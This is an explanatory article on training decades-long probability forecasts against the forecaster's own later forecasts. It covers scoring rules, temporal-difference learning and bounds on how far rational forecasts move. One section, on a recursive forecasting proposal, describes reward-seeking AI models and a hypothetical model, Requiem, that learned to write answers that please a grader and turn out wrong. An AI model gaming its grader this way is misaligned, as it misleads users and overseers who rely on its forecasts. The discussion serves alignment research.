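# Training decades-long forecasts on later forecasts: sparse evidence and accumulating error

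## Training a forecast on a later forecast

A probability forecast is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely an event is, such as 0.7 for a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The usual way to train a forecaster, whether a person or a computer program, is to wait for the outcome, score the forecast against it and adjust. This is little use when the outcome is decades away, as it is for many questions about advanced artificial intelligence, global catastrophe or the long-run effects of a policy. One alternative is to score today's forecast against the one the same forecaster gives later, after seeing more evidence. Computer scientists have used versions of this idea since a checkers program of the 1950s. In April 2026 the AI safety organization Redwood Research published a proposal to use it to get honest long-range answers from AI models.

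### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

A forecasting question needs a deadline and wording that leaves little room for argument. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) gives a typical example: will the Trump administration officially suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026? The language model being trained sees news published up to January 15 and gives a probability. The question's resolution is the moment when later news settles the answer and anyone can score the forecasts.

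Write p for the forecast and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared error (p − y)². The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: −log p if the event occurred, −log(1 − p) if it did not. Both are penalties, so lower is better. (Some authors flip the sign, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.)

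Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than report the probability it really believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score strictly proper when every other report does worse, and both of these pass that test too. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, its expected penalty is

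q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q. For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero also gives p = q.

Absolute error, |y − p|, which the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) discusses alongside the other two scores, lacks this property. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance expects an absolute error of 0.18 from forecasting 10%, but only 0.10 from forecasting 0%. A forecaster trained on absolute error therefore learns to call unlikely events impossible. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.09 for the honest forecast and 0.10 for forecasting 0%. Under the log score, forecasting 0% risks an infinite penalty, so *Future-as-Label* (2026), which describes training with this score, keeps all forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999.

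Training language models this way works. In *Future-as-Label*, the model answers each question four separate times, and after the question resolves, training makes answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used the Brier score and more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its small model's calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur) improved by 30 to 40%. The model ended up about level with Claude Opus 4.5 and cost a twentieth as much to run.

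All of this requires many questions that have already resolved but whose answers the model does not know. News archives supply plenty of questions that resolve within weeks. To use questions that take 30 years to resolve, a developer would need a model that knows nothing after the mid-1990s, and would still be testing it on the problems of the 1990s.

### Temporal consistency

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening within 30 years. The deadline is a fixed date, so next year's forecast will cover the remaining 29 years. A major scientific assessment will appear during the coming year. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that it will be alarming, which would raise the forecast to 30%, and an 80% chance that it will be reassuring, which would lower the forecast to 5%. The probability-weighted average of next year's possible forecasts is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

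That average has to match today's number. If it came to 12%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 12% today. This is temporal consistency: today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts one expects to give later. In symbols,

p(t) = E[p(t+1)],

where E stands for the average over everything the forecaster might learn between t and t+1, given what it knows at t.

The condition also holds over a second step. Suppose that after an alarming assessment, governments are equally likely to ignore it, which would raise the forecast from 30% to 50%, or to act on it, which would lower the forecast to 10%. After a reassuring assessment, follow-up work has a one-in-four chance of raising the forecast from 5% to 8% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 4%. Weighted by probability, each pair of new forecasts averages to the forecast it came from, and all four again average to 10%.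 The same holds over any number of steps, including the last, when the forecast becomes 0 or 1 because the outcome is known.

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given all that is known now, is its present value. The forecasts can still swing widely. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine a woman whose probability of a Republican presidential win goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then back to 44%. These swings do not by themselves prove that she is irrational. She would be making a mistake if she could have predicted the direction of a revision (a change from one forecast to the next).

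Temporal consistency makes a later forecast usable as a training target, the value toward which training pushes an earlier forecast. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between today's forecast and next year's. The expected penalty is lowest when today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts that might come next year, weighted by their probability. If next year's forecast will be honest and well informed, that average is also the right probability to state today. The log score, adapted to a target between 0 and 1, is optimized by the same forecast.

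The condition is necessary for a good forecaster but far from sufficient. Someone who answers 40% to every question every year never revises a forecast, and so satisfies the condition until the outcomes arrive.

### Temporal-difference learning

The standard account of this kind of training is Sutton (1988), *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. The paper is about prediction in general, and its first example is a weather forecaster who estimates each day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional method waits until Saturday and then corrects both forecasts toward what happened. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days that look like Monday as soon as Tuesday, because Tuesday's forecast is higher.

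The usual update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the program's estimate in its current situation s, V(s′) is its estimate in the next situation, r is any reward received in between, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The step size α sets how far one correction goes. A yes-or-no question pays nothing along the way, so r = 0. Nor does a probability shrink because the answer comes late, so γ = 1. What remains is

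p(t) ← p(t) + α[p(t+1) − p(t)].

With α = 0.1, the next day that looks like Monday gets a forecast of 52.5%. The last forecast before resolution is trained on the outcome itself, because there is no later forecast. Training on one's own later estimates instead of the outcome is called bootstrapping.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, compares training on the outcome with training on the next estimate, using the example of a drive home from work. The driver first expects the trip to take 30 minutes. Rain raises the estimate to 40, a clear highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck raises it back to 40, and the trip takes 43. Training on the outcome would push every estimate toward 43, while temporal-difference training pushes 30 toward 40, 40 toward 35, 35 toward 40, and the last 40 toward 43. These revisions add up to 13 minutes, exactly the error in the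 first estimate. Temporal-difference training therefore splits that error into parts, each available as soon as the next estimate is made.

A later estimate can be a better training target than the actual outcome, as Sutton illustrates with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. One day the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from it into the bad one, and wins anyway. Training on the outcome would mark the unfamiliar position as a winner, whereas temporal-difference training marks it as a likely loss. The second rating is correct because the win came from later luck that had nothing to do with the unfamiliar position.

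Sutton also tested the idea on a toy problem. A walker on a row of five positions steps left or right at random until it falls off one end, and the program must learn the chance of finishing on the right from each position. Across 100 training sets of ten walks each, replayed until the estimates settled, learning from the next prediction gave the smallest error and learning from the outcome gave the largest. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models, training them to classify a text while reading it by aiming the prediction at each word at the prediction one word later. For one family of models, this improved accuracy about as much as using a base model ten times larger would have.

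Sutton points out that the board game argument assumes the player has judged the bad position correctly. If that judgment is wrong, the error carries over to the judgment of the unfamiliar position. The method can also mislead when the outcome depends on how a position was reached. For instance, the bad position might usually lead to a loss but always lead to a win when reached from the unfamiliar one. Sutton proved that a simple version of the method converges on average to the right probabilities, but his proof covers only processes that always end and that the program sees repeatedly.

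### The recursive forecasting proposal

Redwood Research's proposal, Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, uses this method for a different purpose. It focuses mainly on a model that could already make good long-range forecasts but has no reason to. This model is a myopic fitness-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines fitness-seekers as AIs that aim at whatever gets their behavior selected in training, or at something close to it. The classic example wants only high reward on the current training episode. A myopic fitness-seeker cares only about what it can get soon.

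Arun illustrates the problem with an invented model called Requiem. In August 2032, its users find its one-week and two-week forecasts superb and its one-month forecasts better than those of the best human forecasters. They ask it about the presidential election in November. Its answer is more polished and thorough than its short-range ones, but events over the following weeks contradict it. During training, developers could check Requiem against reality only on questions that resolved within about a month. For longer-range questions, a second model graded the answer before the outcome was known, so Requiem learned to write long-range answers that look good to a grader.

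The remedy is to split the three months into one-month steps. In August the developers ask the model to predict its September answer, which will be a prediction of its October answer about the election. In September they ask it to predict the October answer, and in October they ask who will win. They reward each answer a month after the model gives it. The dates and questions below come from Arun; the percentages, which give one candidate's chance of winning, only illustrate the arithmetic.

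| Date | What the model must predict | Forecast | Target, one month later | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Its September 7 answer | 55% | 60% | 0.0025 |
| September 7 | Its October 7 answer | 60% | 70% | 0.01 |
| October 7 | The election | 70% | The candidate wins (100%) | 0.09 |

These forecasts form a chain. Each is trained toward the next, and the last is trained toward the outcome. Each step from a forecast to its target is called a link.

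The argument for honesty starts with the last forecast and works backward. In October the model's answer is scored against the real result with a proper scoring rule, so its best answer is its real probability. In September it is predicting an honest October answer, and by temporal consistency the best prediction of that is its honest probability in September. The same reasoning applies to August. The model never needs to care about anything more than a month away. A model that foresaw a mistake in its own October answer might have an incentive to match it, but Arun replies that the October model will have every incentive to avoid the mistake, provided it is as good at spotting it as the earlier model was. The argument fails without the real result in November, because any set of answers that agree with each other would then score well.

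This scheme has the form of temporal-difference learning with r = 0 and γ = 1, as Arun says. Unlike in ordinary temporal-difference learning, the developers explain the scheme to the model and hope that the incentive alone will change its answers, perhaps before any training, so the model's beliefs matter. If the model suspects that the September comparison will never happen, it goes back to writing whatever it expects an immediate grader to like. The scheme also wouldn't help with a model that is short-sighted but wants something other than reward, such as pleasing the user.

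The forecast must also not affect the outcome, which is a problem for any forecasting method. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a shared forecaster whether their rivals will stay cautious over the next six months. The forecaster predicts a race, each company reads the prediction and speeds up, and the forecast comes true largely because the forecaster made it.

### From three months to thirty years

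The procedure also applies to the event with a 10% chance of happening within 30 years. With yearly forecasts, the chain has 30 links, and today's forecast gets its first target in one year instead of 30. If the model's objective covers only the coming month, the chain needs 360 links. The logic is the same as in the election example, but two difficulties that were minor over three months become serious.

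One problem is that very little evidence arrives in a typical year, whereas an election campaign produces polls every week. Suppose a 10% risk is spread evenly over 30 years and the only news is whether the event has happened yet. The event then has about a 0.35% chance of happening in any one year. If a year passes without it, the forecast should fall from 10% to about 9.7%, because there is one year less in which it could occur. Scoring the 10% forecast against the 9.7% forecast gives a Brier penalty of 0.00001. A real year brings other news as well, but for many long-range questions there isn't much of it.

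The other difficulty is that each target is itself a forecast. Sutton's player had lost from the bad position many times and knew what it was worth. Nobody has a comparable record for 29-year forecasts of an event like this one, and the forecaster may make the same misjudgment next year as today. Suppose a second forecaster puts the 30-year risk at 20% and reasons in the same way. After a year without the event, it moves to 19.4%, for a penalty of 0.00004. Both forecasters now have nearly perfect scores and are temporally consistent, but one gives the event twice the probability that the other does. The outcome could help show which is more accurate, but it may be another 29 years away, and some catastrophes would leave nobody to record it.

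## How far a rational forecast can be expected to move before the outcome

One quiet year barely distinguished the forecasters who started at 10% and 20%. Knowing how much revision to expect over the whole life of a question helps in judging what the remaining years might add. If a forecaster satisfies temporal consistency, the starting forecast alone determines the exact expected sum of squared revisions by the time the question resolves. For a starting forecast of 10%, that sum is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

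### Movement and the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin prove this with two measures, uncertainty and movement. Uncertainty is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no forecast p, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions over a period. A forecast that goes from 10% to 30% and then to 50% has a movement of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

Take a single revision, from p today to p′ next year. The movement is (p′ − p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′). Subtract the second from the first, multiply out, and the squares of p′ cancel:

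(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster knows p today, so 2p − 1 is fixed. Under temporal consistency, the expected value of p′ is p, so p − p′ is zero on average. The right-hand side is therefore zero on average, and expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The same argument covers every later revision, whatever the forecast has become by then. Write u(t) for the uncertainty in year t. When we add up the revisions from year 0 to year T, the uncertainties in between cancel, which leaves

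E[movement from 0 to T] = u(0) − E[u(T)].

If the question has resolved by year T, the last forecast is 0 or 1 and u(T) is zero. The expected total is then u(0), or p(1 − p) for a starting forecast of p. The proof uses nothing about what the evidence is or when it comes. (The total was already in print: Augenblick and Rabin found it in a footnote to a 1977 mathematics paper, without comment.)

We can check this with the scientific assessment from the earlier example, which had a 20% chance of raising the forecast from 10% to 30% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 5%. Expected movement is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.010. Uncertainty starts at 0.09 and becomes 0.21 after the alarming result or 0.0475 after the reassuring one, which averages 0.080. The expected fall in uncertainty is therefore also 0.010, even though the alarming result would more than double it.

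The squared revision from one forecast to the next is the Brier penalty for scoring the first against the second. An honest forecaster who gives a probability of p expects a penalty of p(1 − p) when scored once against the outcome. The expected squared revisions, including the final one to the outcome, also add up to p(1 − p), so the forecaster expects the same total penalty from 30 yearly comparisons, or 360 monthly ones, as from a single comparison after 30 years.

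### Two coins

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 1/4 because only one of the four equally likely sequences is two heads. The expected total of the squared changes in the forecast should therefore be 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
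| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average of the last column is 3/16. No single sequence has that movement.

Now suppose the person sees neither coin until both have landed. The forecast rises from 25% to 100% with probability 1/4, a movement of 9/16, and otherwise falls to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is again 3/16.

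This would not work if we added up the sizes of the revisions without squaring them. With one coin at a time, the forecast moves a total of 75 points if the first toss is heads and 25 if it is tails, for an average of 50. With both coins at once, the average is 37.5 points. If evidence arrives in many tiny pieces, the total movement can exceed any limit even when the forecaster is rational.

### Thirty years at 10%

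The lifetime total for the running example is 0.09. Dividing it evenly over 30 years gives 0.003 a year. The square root of that is 0.055, so the typical (root-mean-square) yearly revision is 5.5 percentage points. Dividing the total over 360 months instead gives 0.00025 a month, which makes the typical monthly revision 1.6 points.

| Starting forecast | Lifetime expected movement | Per year | Typical yearly revision | Per month | Typical monthly revision |
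|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00033 | 1.8 points | 0.000028 | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.003 | 5.5 points | 0.00025 | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0083 | 9.1 points | 0.00069 | 2.6 points |

Twelve monthly revisions of 1.6 points typically add up to a yearly revision of about 5.5 points rather than 19, because a rational forecaster's revisions have no tendency to go in the same direction. The variance of the yearly revision is the sum of the monthly variances, so its typical size is 1.6 × √12.

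A forecaster may rarely make a revision of the typical size. At a forecast of 1%, the typical revision is 1.8 points, but the forecast can fall by at most one point. That fall contributes only 0.0001, so most of the expected 0.00033 has to come from occasional large rises. The same can happen at 10%. If the only news is whether the event has happened yet, expected movement in the first year is about 0.0028, close to the even share, and nearly all of it comes from the 0.35% chance of a jump to 100%. In almost every year, the revision is 0.3 points.

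A 30-year forecast that starts at 10% could have an expected squared revision of exactly 0.003 every year, whatever has happened so far, but only if evidence arrived in a pattern that few real questions produce. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) examines how a novelist or the organizer of a sport should reveal an outcome to create the most suspense, which in its model depends on the expected squared revision in the next period. The best approach is to hold that expectation constant. For a yes-or-no question, the only way to do so is for uncertainty to fall by the same amount each period on every path. The 10% forecast would then have a 99.5% chance of slipping to 9.6% in the first year and a 0.5% chance of jumping to 90.4%. Later jumps would be larger and less likely, reaching almost 100 points in the final year.

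The movement is also not especially likely to be spread evenly over the years, even when averaged over all the ways events might go, because much of the evidence about a distant event may arrive shortly before it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) studied prices from sports betting and S&P 500 options, and found that movement generally increased as resolution approached in both markets. Those contracts lasted hours or months, so they are weak evidence about a 30-year question, but the reason seems general: today's news is much more useful for predicting where the index will stand tomorrow than where it will stand in three months. If half of the 0.09 fell in the last five years, the first 25 years would account for 0.045, or 0.0018 a year, and a typical early revision would be 4.2 points. The pattern could be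 reversed for a question whose main uncertainty will be resolved soon. The figure of 0.003 a year is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows the timing, but how far real forecasts move has to be measured.

The expected total movement also depends on the forecaster's starting probability. A forecaster who starts at 20% expects a total movement of 0.16 over the life of the forecast, which corresponds to 7.3 points in a typical year.

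### The same result in bits

Training with the log score calls for a different pair of measures. Uncertainty becomes entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is the log penalty that an honest forecaster expects, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. In place of the squared revision stands the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new forecast from the old one,

D = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)].

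The divergence D is the extra log penalty that a forecaster who now believes p′ would expect from sticking with p. Its expected value equals the expected fall in entropy. D can be written as −H(p′) − p′ log₂ p − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p). Because p′ equals p on average, the last two terms average H(p), so the expected divergence is H(p) minus the expected value of H(p′).

A forecast of 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits. This is the total information expected over the life of the question, or about 0.016 bits a year if it arrives evenly. The total is 0.08 bits for a 1% forecast and 1 bit for a 50% forecast. The scientific assessment would supply 0.064 bits on average, about 14% of the total for a 10% forecast, compared with 11% when measured in squared revisions. The shares differ because entropy gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, such as a move from 1% to 0.1%.

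Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that these are two cases of a general rule. For any decision that depends on an unknown fact, uncertainty can be measured by what the decision-maker expects to lose by not knowing the fact, and a piece of news by how much it improves the decision. The expected fall in uncertainty then always equals the expected amount of news. Reporting a probability under the Brier score is one such decision, and reporting it under the log score is another. Each measure of uncertainty has its own matching measure of news, so squared revisions cannot replace divergence in the entropy calculation. Frankel and Kamenica also prove that no measure of uncertainty matches the ordinary distance between two forecasts, which explains the problem with the unsquared coin revisions.

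### When training stops before the outcome

Most training on a 30-year question will end while the question is still open. The term E[u(T)] then stays in the equation, and expected movement equals only the expected reduction in uncertainty by that date. If our coin watcher leaves after the first toss, the forecast is 50% or 0% with equal probability. Expected movement so far is 1/16 and expected remaining uncertainty is 1/8, which add up to the original uncertainty of 3/16.

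In the running example, if expected movement is spread evenly over time, a developer who trains for five years can expect a movement of 0.015, with 0.075, or five-sixths of the total, still to come. After ten years, the expected movement is 0.03, with 0.06 still to come. Expected movement over any period cannot exceed the starting uncertainty, because the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative, but it can be as low as zero. If no evidence arrives, a rational forecast stays at 10% and its uncertainty does not fall.

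The same happens if evidence arrives and the forecaster never looks at it. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who misses some of the news still satisfies the equation, because their beliefs are rational for someone who saw less. Five years without a revision could therefore mean that little happened or that the forecaster was not paying attention.

### Why one path can be far from the average

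Each revision changes how much movement to expect afterward, so the expected remainder can't be found by subtracting past movement from 0.09. If the assessment is alarming and the forecast rises to 30%, it has moved by 0.04 and has an expected 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 still to come, for a total of 0.25. If the assessment is reassuring, the forecast has moved by 0.0025 and has an expected 0.0475 to come, for a total of 0.05. The weighted average of the two totals is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09.

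Very large totals are rare because movement is never negative, so a few huge values would pull the average above 0.09. If the total reached 1.8 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09 to the average. Augenblick and Rabin lower this 5% cutoff to 1.64 by also limiting the variance of the total. That limit is still very loose for one question, since a forecast revised yearly for 30 years would have to change by about 23 points every year to reach it. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoffs are lower. For a starting forecast of 50%, the same method gives 2.69, but they believe the real figure is near 1.31.

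A small total on a single question is not enough to judge whether a forecaster is rational. When a forecast starts at 10% and the only news over 30 years is whether the event has happened, there is a 90% chance that it never happens. The forecast then declines slowly to zero, and its total movement is about 0.0003. In the other 10% of cases, the total is between 0.81 and 1. The average is 0.09, which is far from the total on any path. Tests of rationality based on the theorem therefore pool many forecasts, as Augenblick and Rabin do for people and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) does for AI agents.

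### Forecasts of dates and other quantities

Forecasters often answer a different kind of question, such as the year in which some technology will arrive. Their reported expectation should also be a martingale, but we need to know more than the expectation to put a similar limit on how far it moves.

If an event has a 2% chance of happening every year until it occurs, the expected wait is always 50 years. Each year that passes without the event therefore moves the expected date one year later, and a rational forecaster may make this revision every year for decades. The revisions are consistent because each year also has a 2% chance of bringing the event, 49 years earlier than expected, so the average revision is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49 = 0.

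A rarer and larger possible jump in one direction can justify a bigger likely shift in the other. An expected date of 2060 can have a 99% chance of falling to 2050 next year if it has a 1% chance of jumping to 3050. Augenblick and Rabin prove more generally that, for any sequence of reported expectations, one can construct possible outcomes and evidence under which a rational forecaster would almost certainly report that sequence. An expectation can swing between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times if outcomes of plus or minus ten billion are possible, because a minute chance of an extreme outcome balances each swing. Arrival dates cannot lie in the past, which rules out some sequences, but they can lie arbitrarily far in the future, which is enough to remove any general limit on expected movement.

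The variance of a quantity shows how much movement to expect in a forecast of it. If the variance is finite, the expected movement in the reported expectation equals the expected fall in the variance. In the 2% example, the variance of the arrival date and the expected total of the squared revisions are both 2,450 square years. For a yes-or-no forecast, the variance is p(1 − p), so it can be calculated from the forecast probability alone.

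If a forecaster reports only an expected date, others cannot judge whether a ten-year revision is large. Reporting the variance with each forecast solves this. If all possible dates lie within known limits, those limits give a rougher answer. For an expected date of 2060 and a range from 2030 to 2100, the squared revisions have an expected total of at most (2100 − 2060) × (2060 − 2030) = 1,200 square years. Forecasters can also divide the future into periods and give each a probability, with "never" included in the last. Each period is then a yes-or-no question, and the expected totals for the periods can be added. With five periods at 20% each, the expected total of squared revisions is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8.

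## How much a forecaster can learn from a year of revisions

A forecaster can learn little from a year of revisions, even large ones, because most of the movement comes from unpredictable news. Suppose a forecaster says 5% when the right answer is 10%, and a thirtieth of its uncertainty goes away each year. Its forecast rises by an average of only 0.17 percentage points a year, while the typical revision is about 4 points in either direction. Distinguishing that rise from chance takes about 2,280 independent question-years (a question-year is one year of revisions on one question).

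### What the squared error contains

Write f for today's forecast, T for the later forecast used as its target, and m for the average value that T would take over everything that might happen in between. Then

E[(f − T)²] = (f − m)² + Var(T).

The first term is the forecaster's own error, measured against the average target. The second is the variance of the target, which comes from unpredictable news. If the target is the forecaster's own next forecast and the forecaster is temporally consistent, then m = f, the first term is zero, and the second is the expected movement.

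Training can reduce only the first term, and that term is easier to detect when the target has a small variance. For a question with a 10% chance, the outcome has a variance of 0.09, while a good forecaster's forecast one year from now has a variance of about 0.003 if evidence arrives evenly over 30 years. Those good forecasts make excellent targets if someone else supplies them. A forecaster that says 5% instead of 10% would have an own-error term of 0.05² = 0.0025, nearly as large as the target's variance, and about five independent questions would reveal the gap.

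With bootstrapping, the target is a later forecast that contains most of the forecaster's own error. The noise is therefore small, but training can detect only a small part of the error.

The effect is clear in training that favors the better-scoring of several answers to the same question. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trains this way, with eight answers per question. Suppose one answer is 5% and another is 10%. Under the Brier score, the 10% answer scores better only if the target is above 7.5%. If the target is the model's forecast next year, and that forecast is likely to be about 5%, the 5% answer usually scores better, even when 10% is correct.

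Training on market prices involves a similar trade-off. The blog post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes training language models first on Polymarket prices and later on real outcomes. Training on prices was more stable because prices are less random than outcomes, but it also introduced limits and biases, and the gains carried over poorly to other kinds of questions. The blogger suspects that heavily traded questions attract so much online commentary that the model learned to look up a good forecast instead of working one out.

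### How fast a wrong forecast corrects itself

A forecaster with a wrong starting probability can still read the evidence correctly. That means it knows how likely each piece of news would be if the event were going to happen, and how likely if it weren't. Suppose it gives probability p to every question in a large group, and the event will actually happen in a fraction q of them. Let V be the movement that the forecaster expects over some period. Its actual average revision over that period is

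(q − p) × V / [p(1 − p)].

This follows from Bayes' rule. Let a be the probability of a particular piece of news if the event will happen, and b its probability if the event won't. The forecaster expects the news with probability P = pa + (1 − p)b, but it really arrives with probability Q = qa + (1 − q)b. After seeing it, the forecaster revises by

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(a − b) / P.

Since Q − P = (q − p)(a − b), we can write

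Q = P × {1 + (q − p)(p′ − p) / [p(1 − p)]}.

Averaging the revision p′ − p over all possible news, using the real probabilities Q, gives two terms. The 1 in the braces contributes the average revision under the forecaster's own probabilities, which is zero by temporal consistency. The other part contributes the average squared revision, V, multiplied by (q − p) / [p(1 − p)].

The ratio V / [p(1 − p)] is the share of its uncertainty that the forecaster expects to lose during the period, and on average the forecast closes the same share of its gap. The average revision is therefore the whole gap if the outcome becomes known during the period, and a thirtieth of the gap if the forecaster expects to lose a thirtieth of its uncertainty.

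Augenblick and Rabin note the direction of this drift in a footnote. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove a more general result in *Information Validates the Prior*. If Anne and Bob start with different beliefs, then under certain conditions Anne expects more informative evidence to bring Bob's estimate closer to her starting estimate.

For p = 5% and q = 10%, the gap is 5 points, and the expected drift in one year is a thirtieth of that, or 0.17 points. The expected movement is 0.0475 / 30, or about 0.0016, and its square root gives a typical revision of 4.0 points. Even with unlimited questions, one year of training toward next year's forecasts would raise today's forecast only from 5% to 5.17%. A developer who had measured the drift precisely could multiply it by 30 to recover the whole gap, but would have to assume that the forecaster reads evidence correctly and that a thirtieth is the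 right share.

The drift can also be hard to see because it can come from a few large revisions. Suppose a forecaster gives each event a 5% chance of happening within 30 years, when the true chance is 10%. Suppose also that the events that do happen are equally likely to happen in any of those years, and that the only news is whether they have happened yet. On average, one event in 300 happens in the first year, and its forecast jumps from 5% to 100%. The other 299 forecasts each fall by 0.16 points, away from the true 10%. The average revision is still upward, by 0.16 points. But a forecaster with 100 such questions has a 72% chance of seeing none of the events in the first year, in which case every revision is downward.

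### How many question-years it takes

With n independent question-years, the average revision has a standard error of √(V/n). The drift equals two standard errors when

n = 4p(1 − p) / [share × (q − p)²],

where the share is the fraction of uncertainty that goes away in a year. For the example, this gives 4 × 0.0475 × 30 / 0.0025 = 2,280 question-years. With real outcomes the share is 1, and the answer is 76 resolved questions. The two samples hold the same information, since 76 questions followed for 30 years make 2,280 question-years. Among those 76 questions the forecaster expects 3.8 events, and on average 7.6 happen.

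| Forecast | True chance | Drift per year | Typical yearly revision | Question-years needed | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.03 points | 1.8 points | 11,880 | 396 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.17 points | 4.0 points | 2,280 | 76 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.03 points | 5.5 points | 108,000 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.33 points | 5.5 points | 1,080 | 36 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.33 points | 9.1 points | 3,000 | 100 |

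These counts are calculations from the formula, not measurements. They rest on the favorable assumptions that the forecaster reads evidence correctly and reports without random noise, that the evidence arrives evenly, that the question-years are independent, and that every forecast in the group is wrong by the same amount in the same direction. If the forecaster is too low on half the questions and too high on the other half, the average drift is close to zero, and someone has to separate the two groups before looking for drift.

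Two standard errors is also a modest standard. A sample of 2,280 question-years would pass it only about half the time, and an 80% chance of passing takes roughly twice as many. The formula also uses the spread of revisions that the forecaster expects. When the evidence comes as rare jumps upward, the true spread is larger, though in the 5% example the variance is at most double. (A forecaster that also misreads the evidence in the same way every year has a different problem, because those errors add up along the chain.)

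The same ratio of drift to noise applies to training, even though training involves no significance test. Each update moves the forecaster by a small fraction of one revision. Over 2,280 question-years, the revisions add up to about 380 points in the right direction, plus or minus about 190 from chance. Over 100 question-years, they add up to 17 points, plus or minus 40.

A simulation by Augenblick and Rabin provides a check on the formula for questions followed almost to certainty. Their simulated forecaster read evidence correctly but started at 60% when it should have started at 50%. A simple test for average drift detected the error in 11% of samples with 10 questions, 20% with 30 and 52% with 100. This agrees with the formula, which gives 96 questions for a drift of two standard errors, the point at which a test should succeed about half the time. Their own test, which compares movement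 with the fall in uncertainty, detected the error only 5 to 6% of the time, about as often as it rejects a perfectly rational forecaster. That test is meant to find bad reasoning about evidence, so a developer who wants to find bad starting probabilities needs the drift test or real outcomes.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained its models on 7,076 questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days. If a long question loses a thirtieth of its uncertainty each year, a developer would need about 212,000 question-years to get as much evidence about starting probabilities. With 1,000 long questions, that would take about 212 years, even if all the questions were independent.

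### A forecaster that never moves

V in the drift formula is the movement the forecaster itself expects, given how it interprets the news. A forecaster that treats all evidence as irrelevant expects no movement, so V and its drift are both zero. Training can't correct it, however wrong it is and however many question-years are used, just as training can't correct the forecaster that answers 40% to everything.

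Correction slows in proportion when a forecaster misses some of the evidence. A forecaster that takes in only enough evidence to produce half the expected movement drifts half as fast, so in the 5% example it needs 4,560 question-years instead of 2,280. Bootstrapping therefore helps least when forecasters take in the least evidence.

Comparing the last forecast with the outcome would expose the mistake, but on a 30-year question that comparison comes 30 years later, and at first it corrects only the last forecast in the chain. Until then, a developer needs evidence from outside the chain, such as outcomes on other questions or the revisions of a different forecaster that does read the news.

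### Random noise and how often to read the forecast

Some revisions reflect no news. A language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day because it generates its reasoning partly at random. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The five forecasts for each question had a standard deviation averaging 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with its smaller version. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), rerunning a small Qwen model with a new random seed changed its forecast by 6 points on average, even though each forecast was the median of five samples.

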